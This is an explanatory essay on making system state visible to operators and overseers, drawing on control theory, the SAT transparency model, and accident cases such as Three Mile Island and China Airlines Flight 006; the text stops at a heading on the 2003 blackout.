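# Transparency in safety-critical design: making system state visible to operators and overseers

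## What does it mean to make a system's state visible?

In safety-critical design, transparency means building a machine so that the people who run or supervise it can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers and psychologists have studied transparency in reactors, cockpits, military drones, cars and, more recently, AI systems.

Two kinds of lamp in a reactor control room illustrate the difference between showing a command and showing a system's actual state. A pressurised-water reactor has a relief valve that opens when pressure in the cooling system climbs too high, typically at about 2,425 pounds per square inch, and should close once the pressure has dropped by about 50. A command lamp lights when the control system signals the valve to close, while a position lamp lights when a sensor on the discharge pipe confirms that it has closed. The two lamps agree as long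 as the valve works, so it doesn't matter then which one the panel has.

A lamp that shows the command to close a valve and a lamp that shows the valve's actual position disagree when the valve sticks open. The signal closes the valve through a solenoid, a linkage and the valve's own moving parts. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had records of relief valves sticking open because of mechanical failure, a broken solenoid linkage, corrosion and foreign material. The command lamp takes its signal upstream of all these faults, so it lights in every one of those cases. The operators at Three Mile Island had only a command lamp in 1979. In its summary of that accident, the UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that a command to close is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

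### State, feedback and observability

The state of a system is the set of facts about it at a given moment that determine what it will do next, given its inputs. Engineers often write this as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where x is the state, u stands for the inputs, and f is the rule that carries the system from one moment to the next. The signal to close the valve belongs to u. The valve's position belongs to x. A command lamp therefore displays an input, and trouble starts when people read it as a display of the state.

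Feedback is information about a system's actual state, returned to whoever or whatever is controlling the system. By that definition, the command lamp gives operators no feedback on the valve, because it shows only that a command was sent.

People seldom see a system's full state. They see outputs, such as gauge readings and lamps, and infer the rest. In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems with feedback, a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs over time, together with the known inputs. For example, a log of a car's position is enough to calculate its speed, but finding its position from a log of its speed, however long, also requires knowing where the car started.

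In June 1985, an operator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio wrongly inferred that a relief valve had closed. The valve had opened three times, and the third time it failed to close promptly. A summary display of the plant's safety status was out of service. A lamp on a wall several feet from the control panel showed the valve's position, but according to the NRC nobody looked at it. The operator relied instead on the pressure gauge, which seemed steady. He shut a backup valve as a precaution, which stopped the loss of coolant. The plant's state was observable, since its instruments were good enough to show that the valve had not closed, but this did not guarantee that the operator would notice.

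### Operators, overseers and automation

An operator is a person who runs the system in real time, such as a pilot or a control-room operator. An overseer is a person or body that supervises, certifies, audits or investigates the system and can order it changed or stopped.

Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person used to perform. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) distinguishes automation in the narrow sense, which follows programmed rules towards a fixed result as a thermostat does, from autonomous systems, which learn from their surroundings and whose behaviour nobody can directly predict. Much of the literature calls either kind an "agent". In human supervisory control, a person's job is to monitor such a machine, receive feedback from it and give it commands.

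Most automation has modes, which are settings that change how it responds to inputs. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode keeps the aircraft at a chosen height, while in vertical-speed mode it keeps a chosen rate of climb or descent. The mode is part of the system's state but often has few outward signs, since an aircraft can fly the same path for a while under either of two modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another.

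Researchers on transparency usually take their definition of situation awareness from the engineer Mica Endsley. In 1995 she described it as a state of knowledge about a changing environment and divided it into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what comes next. Transparency concerns the design of whatever lies between the machine's state and a person's awareness of it.

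### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "transparent" in two nearly contradictory senses. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into".

A machine is transparent in the seeing-through sense when its user stops noticing it, like a clean pane of glass. A surgeon or bomb-disposal technician working through a remote-controlled robot wants to feel the object at the far end and forget the robot, so designers cut delays and enrich the sensory feedback until the robot seems absent. The seeing-into sense applies to a machine that shows its workings, such as a watch with a glass back.

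Seeing-through design is often right. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects for loss of traction during braking and steering and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little technical reason to show drivers its inner workings. But the approach assumes that the hidden function will never need a human to step in. Boeing made that assumption about MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX that was involved in two fatal crashes. Skraaning and colleagues treat the case as a caution to designers, not as a refutation of seeing-through design, partly because showing everything can overload operators.

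From here on, "transparency" means being able to see into a system. The idea is older than the word. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) that earlier researchers called it visibility or observability, using "observability" more loosely than control theorists do. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer "apparency", a term coined in 1978, because, unlike "transparency", it cannot mean its own opposite, but it has not caught on.

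Even researchers who define transparency as seeing into a system differ on whether it is a state of the operator or a property of the interface, and this affects what experiments can test. Bhaskara describes transparency as the operator's awareness of what an agent is doing and intends. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) define it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. If transparency is awareness, then "transparency improves awareness" is true by definition and no experiment could test it. Chen and colleagues' definition leaves open whether a transparent display helps operators.

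### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, also proposed the model that later work cites most. They named it the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, and it sorts what a display might show into three levels modelled on Endsley's:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
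- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account when planning.
- Level 3 covers its projections: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success, and the uncertainty attached to both.

Slides on the model from the US National Academies website phrase these as questions. What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? Why is it doing that? What should the operator expect to happen?

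In an invented example, an airliner's autopilot must descend from 36,000 feet to 24,000 feet by a waypoint 45 nautical miles ahead. A level 1 display shows that the aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute towards a target of 24,000. Level 2 adds that the autopilot is using this rate because a steeper descent would exceed the speed limit, and that its plan relies on a wind forecast loaded before departure. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. At a ground speed of 420 knots, the aircraft will cover 42 miles during the six-minute descent and level off three miles before the waypoint. A tailwind 30 knots stronger than forecast would use up that margin, and one 60 knots stronger would put the aircraft about 750 feet too high at the waypoint.

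Different mistakes show up at different levels. If the pilot typed 14,000 instead of 24,000, the error is visible in the target on the level 1 display. If the forecast is six hours old, the error is in the reasoning, and a pilot who sees only the target and the rate of descent can't find it. If every entry is correct but the margin is thin, only the projection shows it.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not claim this about their own levels, and say that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A pilot is in roughly that position when a controller asks, "can you make 24,000 by the waypoint?", and can review the rationale later.

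One weakness is that level 1 groups the system's state with its goal. "Valve closing" might describe an intention or a measurement, so a designer could nominally satisfy the model with a lamp that shows only the command. A level 1 display needs to distinguish the two, for instance by showing the target altitude next to the measured altitude.

Designers have also interpreted the levels differently. Skraaning and colleagues found that interfaces built on the model put the same kind of content at different levels, sometimes within a single design, which makes the experiments that use it hard to compare. An alternative framework by Joseph Lyons, which Bhaskara discusses alongside SAT, emphasises how the machine senses its surroundings more than SAT does. For example, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can discount its advice once the ground sensors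 have failed. Lyons's framework also places more emphasis on the current division of labour between person and machine.

Chen and colleagues argue that such displays should give operators calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's real reliability, so a good display of an unreliable machine should lower trust. Operators can err by accepting bad advice (misuse) or rejecting good advice (disuse). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking it, leads to misuse. Calibrated trust and automation bias can look the same in a test that counts only how often people agree with the machine, so a fair test must include cases in which the machine is wrong.

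### Who is looking, and how soon

The SAT model is meant for operators, but other people also need to see the system's state, and the time available to read it varies widely. A pilot may have only seconds, so the display can't include anything that takes long to read, and every item on it takes attention from the others.

A supervisor who reviews a shift or a fleet of vehicles has hours, and can use trends, logs and comparisons that would only distract a pilot. But help from someone this far removed from the operation can easily come too late. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear plants had to provide a shift technical advisor, an engineer who could help operators understand a complicated emergency. During the 1985 event at Davis-Besse, the advisor was on call and was allowed ten minutes to reach the control room. The NRC found that the event was essentially over when he arrived.

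Certifiers and accident investigators work over months, either judging whether a design is safe enough to permit or finding out why it failed. Skraaning and colleagues therefore set two separate requirements for automated plants: comprehensibility, so that operators can understand and predict the automation's behaviour, and traceability, so that owners and regulators can find out how a failure happened. A system can meet one requirement without the other. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* records that the reactor's supplier had installed a special data recorder during start-up and never removed it. The recorder preserved a large amount of information for later analysis, but during the accident the operators had not known that their valve was open. Regulators had not required such a recorder, so investigators had its data only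 because the supplier had left it in place by oversight.

The engineering body IEEE has tried to turn these differences into testable requirements. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft standard that scores an autonomous system from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The user of a care robot should be able to ask why it did something and, for a higher score, what it would do if the user fell. Investigators need a record of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. There is no overall score, so a robot can score well for users and still get 0 for investigators.

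### A running system and its documents

For certifiers, the same draft standard calls for documents: a technical specification and evidence of testing at the lowest level, then source code and, for systems that learn, details of the training data. Companies and governments often call publishing such material "transparency", but it does not provide a view of the running system. In the equation given earlier, source code describes f, the rule, but does not contain x, the current state. A pilot who had memorised every line of the autopilot's code would still need an instrument to see which mode it was in. Conversely, someone who sees the state but does not know the rule cannot predict what comes next. Certifiers mostly need the rule, while operators mostly need the state and enough of the rule to understand it.

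Publishing the code helps less with modern AI systems than with an autopilot, because their behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than from rules engineers wrote by hand. Skraaning and colleagues suggest a "translucent box" for such systems, between a glass box, whose workings are open to view, and a black box, which shows only its inputs and outputs. It would give operators a simplified but useful rationale without a full understanding.

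In AI research, interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Faithfulness is how closely a stated reason, in that text or elsewhere, matches the process that produced the output. Monitorability is how well a monitor, either a person or another program, can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour from the material available to it.

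## Why would visibility make a system safer?

The argument for visibility starts from how control works. A controller, whether a thermostat or a pilot, compares the actual state of a system with the desired state and acts on the difference. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, applied this idea to people who supervise machines. Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was answering critics who blamed industrial accidents on too much automation. He thought the real fault was that automatic equipment gave its supervisors too little feedback. In steps, the argument is:

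1. A controller can correct only the deviations it detects.
2. Automation that silently compensates for a fault removes the signs of that fault.
3. People stay in charge to handle the cases that automation cannot.
4. Someone who takes over must already know the system's state, because there may be no time to work it out.
5. People therefore need continual information about the state, even while the automation is coping.

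Few people dispute that undetected deviations go uncorrected. The other steps in the argument depend on how machines and people behave in practice. Norman took his evidence from aviation, which he considered the best-documented industry.

### What the autopilot masked on China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost thrust. The left engines were now producing more thrust than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not move the rudder, which could have opposed the turn directly, so it had to turn the wheel further and further as the aircraft slowed.

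Norman's summary implies that the crew did not know anything was wrong. But the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the work of the US National Transportation Safety Board, records that the flight engineer saw the engine fail to respond and told the captain that it had flamed out. What the captain did not see was how hard the autopilot was working. The flight data recorder preserved both the autopilot's correction and the aircraft's bank:

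| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of this record, the wheel's deflection more than tripled while the bank hardly changed. A pilot looking only at the attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, would have seen nearly level flight. Then the autopilot reached its limit and the aircraft began rolling to the right. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived. He regained steady flight at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

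The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Norman blamed the lack of feedback. The recorder data give some support to both explanations. Until 10:13:58 the only clear signs of trouble were the falling airspeed and the wheel, and the wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan. After that, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank, but he was watching the airspeed. He also had not followed his training manual, which told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. Following that procedure would have required him to look at the wheel.

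In another of Norman's cases, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, the crew caught the problem earlier. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer was feeding all three engines from one fuel tank when he noticed the level dropping in a different tank. Although he could not explain it, he told the captain, who sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Neither pilot had noticed the autopilot slowly turning the wheel in front of them to keep the aircraft level.

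While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer missed the wheel's position again, even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it fits Norman's view that the wheel accurately showed the autopilot's effort yet was poor at drawing attention to it.

### The autopilot and the first officer

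Norman used a thought experiment to separate the effects of automation from the effects of a lack of feedback. A captain hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand, so in both cases the captain is no longer flying. A first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it and wonder aloud why, whereas the autopilot would turn the wheel without reporting it. Norman concluded that a captain can safely give up manual control as long as whoever or whatever takes it keeps the captain informed.

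The comparison assumes that the crew talk to each other, and another of Norman's cases shows that they may not. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and its captain died. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low, but the captain did not answer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack, but he rarely answered such calls even when he was well. He was also the airline's president and had just hired the first officer, who did not take over.

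United Airlines had earlier studied the same problem in a simulator by having captains pretend to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the situation. Norman cites the crash to show that a lack of feedback can be deadly even without automation. Replacing a machine with a person therefore does not by itself make the system's state visible.

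According to Norman, designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level is finished once the device does so, and during normal operation nobody seems to need to know how much correction the device is applying.

Some of the missing feedback would be easy to add. On Flight 006, an alert set to go off when the control wheel had turned 20 degrees would have done so about 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Norman thought any competent programmer could write one. But the next fault will involve a different system and a different anomaly, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build automation that would recognise unusual conditions in general and point them out as naturally as a colleague would. He described existing automation as stuck at an awkward intermediate level, powerful enough to take over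 the work but not intelligent enough to handle every abnormality or discuss what it was doing. He advised making it either simpler or more intelligent.

### What people need to know before they take over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the people who supervise automation end up with the hardest work. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Takeover is usually needed when something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation. But the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the process by hand every day.

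A skilled operator may still not know the current state of the system. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they took in readings and also made predictions and decisions that they could use later. An operator who has to take over suddenly has none of this and must act on minimal information. This is the reason to give operators information continually, since a display that comes on only in an emergency leaves them no time to build up such a picture.

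Bainbridge also described the masking that Norman later illustrated. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting each change as it occurs, so no trend appears until the situation is beyond control. She recommended that automatic equipment monitor itself for unusual corrections and fail obviously. She argued that gradual degradation, which engineers often admire, makes a failure harder to spot.

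Visibility of this kind can reduce performance. Companies install computers partly because computers make decisions faster than people and consider more factors, so a person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are less efficient. Otherwise operators can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

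In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, puts the same concern into a general theory of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, human or automatic, has a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. In a person this is usually called a mental model, and in software it may be a handful of variables. The controller uses the model to choose its actions, and feedback from the process keeps the model up to date. If the feedback is missing or wrong, the model drifts away from the real state, and an action that seems sensible according to the model can be dangerous. Leveson argues that operators of modern systems often do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system, rather than through random slips.

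Software can make the same kind of mistake. Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software interpreted sensor noise as a sign that it had landed, and so failed to control its descent speed. But Leveson does not trace every accident to a faulty process model. A controller with an accurate model can still have a bad rule for choosing what to do, and better feedback would not fix that.

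### What measurements can reveal

Control theory has an exact test for whether a set of instruments can reveal a system's state. For a linear system with no outside inputs, write

x' = Ax

y = Cx

where x is the list of n state variables, x' is their rate of change, y is what the instruments measure, and A and C are matrices of constants. An observer who records y over time also learns how fast y is changing. Since y' = Cx' = CAx, the rate of change provides more equations for the same unknowns. The next rate of change provides CA²x, and so on.

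Stacking C, CA and so on up to CA^(n−1) gives the observability matrix. Its rank is the number of independent equations it contains. If the rank is n (full rank), the observer can solve for the entire state. If the rank is lower, some different states produce identical measurements no matter how long the observer watches.

Take a tank with level x1, which leaks at a constant rate x2. The level falls at the leak rate and the leak rate does not change, so

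x1' = −x2

x2' = 0

and the rows of A are (0, −1) and (0, 0). With a gauge that measures the level, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0, −1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the gauge reveals both the level and the leak. For example, if the gauge reads 100 centimetres at noon and 97 at one o'clock, the tank is losing 3 centimetres an hour and will be empty in a little over 32 hours. A single reading would have revealed the level but not the leak.

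If a meter that measures only the leak rate replaces the level gauge, C becomes (0, 1) and CA becomes (0, 0), so the rank is 1. A reading of 3 centimetres an hour fits a full tank as well as a nearly empty one, and more readings don't help distinguish them.

Adding an automatic refill valve to the tank shows how compensation hides a fault. If the valve lets water in exactly as fast as it leaks out, the level no longer changes, so x1' = 0. With only a level gauge, CA is now (0, 0) and the rank falls from 2 to 1. The gauge reads 100 centimetres all day whether the leak is 3 centimetres an hour or 30. A meter on the refill pipe would restore the missing information, because the refill rate equals the leak rate. The control wheel on Flight 006 was the equivalent of that meter. The valve has a limit too, and if the leak exceeds that limit, the level starts to fall. An operator with only the level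 gauge first learns of the leak then, when the valve has no capacity left.

The theorem assumes exact measurements and a correct model of the system. If the level gauge can be wrong by 1 centimetre in either direction, two readings might differ by 2 centimetres without any leak. A leak of 0.1 centimetres an hour would take 20 hours to exceed that margin, so a state can be observable in theory and still take too long to detect.

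More importantly, the theorem does not account for the person reading the measurements, who may overlook or misread them, as the operator at Davis-Besse did. The crew in the fuel-leak case could see both a moving wheel and a falling fuel gauge, but noticed only the gauge.

### Five conditions for preventing harm

For visibility to prevent harm, five things have to go right:

- **The signal tracks the state.** A lamp that shows the command to close a valve fails this test when the valve sticks open.
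- **Someone notices it.** The wheel on Flight 006 accurately showed how much the autopilot was correcting, but the captain wasn't looking at it.
- **That person understands it.** As Flight 006 rolled over, the pilots saw their attitude indicators swing round and decided that the instruments had failed. The NTSB found that the facts did not support this and that the pilots had probably become disoriented. The captain recovered once the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon.
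- **It arrives in time.** Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite a review which found that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 800 metres in that time.
- **It reaches someone able to act.** Saghafian and colleagues distinguish an overseer's "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge to understand the system, from "causal power", the ability to intervene. First officers in the United simulator study had working controls but were reluctant to take over from a captain.

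The list is a synthesis of the work of Norman, Bainbridge, Leveson and Saghafian and colleagues, none of whom presents it in this form. Treating the conditions as a chain makes it possible to estimate how often they all hold:

P(all five) = P(tracks) × P(noticed, given that it tracks) × P(understood, given both) × P(in time, given all three) × P(able to act, given all four)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps because the steps affect one another. For instance, an overloaded operator is more likely both to miss a signal and to misread one. If the probability of success were 0.9 at each of the five steps, the overall probability would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the system would still fail in roughly four cases out of ten. To succeed in 90% of cases, it would need about 0.98 at each step.

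Improving the weakest step helps most. If four steps stay at 0.9 and the chance that anyone notices the signal is only 0.2, the whole chain succeeds about 13% of the time. A perfect sensor would raise that to about 15%, while raising the chance of noticing to 0.9 would bring it back to 59%. Real values would vary by fault, and the person may still choose the wrong action even when all five conditions hold.

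### Safeguards that need no observer

Many safeguards protect people without anyone seeing the system's state. *Engineering a Safer World* calls these passive controls because they keep a system safe just by being there. Old railway semaphores had weights that dropped the signal arm to "stop" if the control cable broke. Some interlocks physically prevent two valves from being open together. A containment vessel holds in whatever leaks from the equipment inside it, whether or not an operator knows.

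Bainbridge also concedes that displays cannot help with failures that develop too quickly for an operator to react, such as those that can develop within seconds and without warning in pressurised-water reactors. These failures require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says the plant should not be built. Norman accepts that perfect automation would not need to give feedback to operators, because it could run without them.

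The case for showing operators the system's state applies mainly to faults that develop slowly enough for a person to respond and that no safeguard already covers. There are many such faults. A passive control handles the hazards its designers anticipated, and Leveson argues that this kind of protection was easier to achieve in older systems, whose physical limits kept them simple.

The state of a system also includes the condition of its safeguards, which can deteriorate. The pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, had many layers of protection before a toxic gas release killed thousands of people in 1984. Leveson notes that poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had undermined these protections, and that the plant's refrigeration was off. Overseers need to know that a safeguard such as an interlock would still work, even though operators may never need to watch it do so.

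### The automation conundrum

A more awkward objection is that people stop watching automation that works well, a problem Endsley calls the automation conundrum. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, greater reliability makes people less vigilant and less aware of the system's status, so they are less able to step in when the automation fails. An accurate display therefore becomes less likely to help as the automation improves.

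Bainbridge had reached a similar conclusion from laboratory studies of vigilance. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. She also did not recommend adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

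An invented example shows how much the conundrum might matter. Suppose a machine fails ten times a year and its supervisor catches nine of those failures, so one gets through. An improved machine fails once a year, but the supervisor has become inattentive and catches only half of its failures, so one gets through every two years. The machine is ten times as reliable, but the system is only twice as safe. Reliable automation can still be worth having, but a safety calculation that assumed the supervisor still caught 90% of failures would underestimate the number getting through by a factor of five. If the supervisor stopped catching failures altogether, one would get through each year, as with the original machine.

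The conundrum is a reason not to rely on displays that people must remember to check. Bainbridge proposed that machines do the routine monitoring and call the operator with sound, using "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Norman was warier of alarms, because having many of them, each with a single fixed threshold, creates new problems. He wanted a continual exchange, like the talk between members of a good crew, that would keep people informed without irritating them, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to design one.

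The two proposals are compatible. An alarm can get the attention of someone who has stopped watching, but that person then needs to know what has been happening to make sense of it. Operators learn how a process behaves by dealing with frequent alarms in their normal work, and they miss this practice when the machine almost never fails. Bainbridge therefore suspected that the most successful automation might need the most investment in operator training.

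## What happened when instruments misreported the state or went silent?

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was running at 97 percent power when, at 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to its steam generators began to stop. Without that water, the generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so the water in the reactor's own cooling loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch, as designed, and a few seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. Its fuel still gave off heat, at first about 6 percent of what it had produced before, and needed water to cool it.

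The pressure soon dropped enough that the control system signaled the valve to close, but the valve stuck open. The panel had only a lamp showing the command sent to the valve, and the operators concluded from it that the valve had shut. According to the Kemeny Commission, the plant had added this lamp after an incident a year earlier, when its relief valve had also stuck open.

The gauge that misled the operators most was working properly. It measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling loop, with water at the bottom and steam at the top. The plant had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so operators judged it from the pressuriser level. This worked at first. The level fell, and 13 seconds into the accident they turned on a pump to add water, according to the account of the first day in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. But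 within a minute, the level was rising while the pressure kept falling.

The relief valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped through it, water rose from the loop to replace it. The drop in pressure also allowed water elsewhere in the loop to boil, and the new steam displaced water there. The pressuriser was therefore filling while the system as a whole lost water.

Training had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, a condition they called "going solid", because the system would then lose its cushion of steam. Emergency pumps had automatically started injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had not reduced the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

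The leak lasted more than two hours and released about 32,000 gallons. At about 5:20 the main coolant pumps began to labour on a mixture of steam and water, and the operators turned them off. Soon after 6:00 the top of the core was uncovered. At about that time, someone who had just arrived for the next shift noticed that the valve's discharge pipe was too hot and stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, called the block valve.

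The Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. It could only guess how much fuel had melted, and cited an NRC estimate of between zero and a few tons. When engineers opened the reactor vessel years later, they learned that about half the fuel had melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, and studies found no clear effect on public health.

### The signs the operators discounted

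Several other instruments showed signs of a leak. At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting in the sump of the containment building, where the temperature and pressure were rising. The discharge pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, as it would be if coolant were flowing through it.

At Three Mile Island, the temperature reading for the discharge pipe was on the back of a seven-foot panel. The plant's procedures required operators to close the block valve whenever the pipe exceeded 130°F, but the Kemeny Commission found that the pipe had been well above that for weeks and nobody had closed the valve. Because high readings were normal, operators could not use them to tell a small, familiar leak from a dangerous one.

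More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A control-room operator had complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

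Other displays also failed. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing information. Several instruments went off scale because they were not designed to track an accident. Operators testified that one of the maintenance tags hanging on the panel covered an indicator lamp for a valve in the emergency feedwater system. On the day of the accident, the emergency feedwater valves were closed when they should have been open.

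The panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the coolant, but the Kemeny Commission noted that nothing on it directly showed when the combination meant the water was turning to steam. At 580°F, for example, water stays liquid at 2,200 pounds per square inch but boils at 1,200. An operator could have worked this out from a table if he had thought to look. The plant's operators knew of the phenomenon but had never had specific training in its dangers.

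Each of the five conditions for preventing harm failed in this accident. The lamp did not reliably show the valve's position. The operators did not notice the temperature of the discharge pipe, or did not think it unusual. They saw the pressuriser level but misunderstood it. The printed log came too late to help. The information that would have helped most, a description of this same sequence of events, never reached them.

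### Operator error or bad design?

The same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where an operator misjudged another relief valve in 1985. On 24 September 1977 the plant lost feedwater, and its relief valve opened and stuck open. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no serious damage.

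The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, investigated. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, one of the company's senior engineers urged it to send operators clear instructions and warned that at full power the same mistake could well uncover the core. An NRC official raised a similar concern in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis in April 1978 and waited nine months for a reply. None of these warnings led to instructions for the operators at Three Mile Island. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

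Other investigators attributed the accident to operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, a control room unsuited to emergencies and the failure to learn from earlier events. It thought these deficiencies made an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable".

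Davis-Besse is the best evidence for the Commission's view. Crews at two plants saw the pressuriser level rise and made the same mistake, which is hard to explain as one crew's lapse. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor during the Davis-Besse incident, makes the same argument.

The instruments at Three Mile Island gave enough information to find the leak, so the plant's state was observable in the control theorist's sense. The Davis-Besse crew found their leak in 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, a newcomer who had not spent two hours believing the valve was shut found it open, using the same instruments as the people who had missed it. Poor design and training made it likely, though not certain, that an ordinary crew would miss the leak. Operator error explains how a minor fault became a serious accident, but a replacement crew would have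 had the same lamp and the same training.

A lamp showing the valve's true position would have removed the false reading and probably shortened the leak. The Commission thought a few inexpensive improvements to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage. But a better lamp would not have changed what the operators believed about a full pressuriser. It also would not have corrected the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve, which omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

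### Why silence is harder to catch than a false reading

The lamp at Three Mile Island gave a false signal, but anyone who compared it with other instruments could find the conflict. A monitor that has stopped working can be harder to detect because it gives no signal. Alarms are silent most of the time, so a failed alarm looks the same as a working alarm that has not been triggered.

How much comfort an operator should take from silence depends on how likely the alarm was to sound if something had gone wrong. By Bayes' rule,

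P(fault | silence) = P(silence | fault) × P(fault) / P(silence)

A hypothetical power grid has a serious fault on one afternoon in 100. Its alarm detects 99 percent of faults and never sounds falsely, so after a silent afternoon, the chance that a fault has gone undetected is about 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm software has stopped, the chance of silence during a fault rises from 0.01 to 0.109 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), and the chance of an undetected fault after a silent afternoon rises to about 1 in 900. If the software has definitely stopped, silence provides no information and the chance returns to 1 in 100. An operator who doesn't know the software has stopped will still believe the chance is 1 in 10,000.

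### The blackout of 14 August 2003

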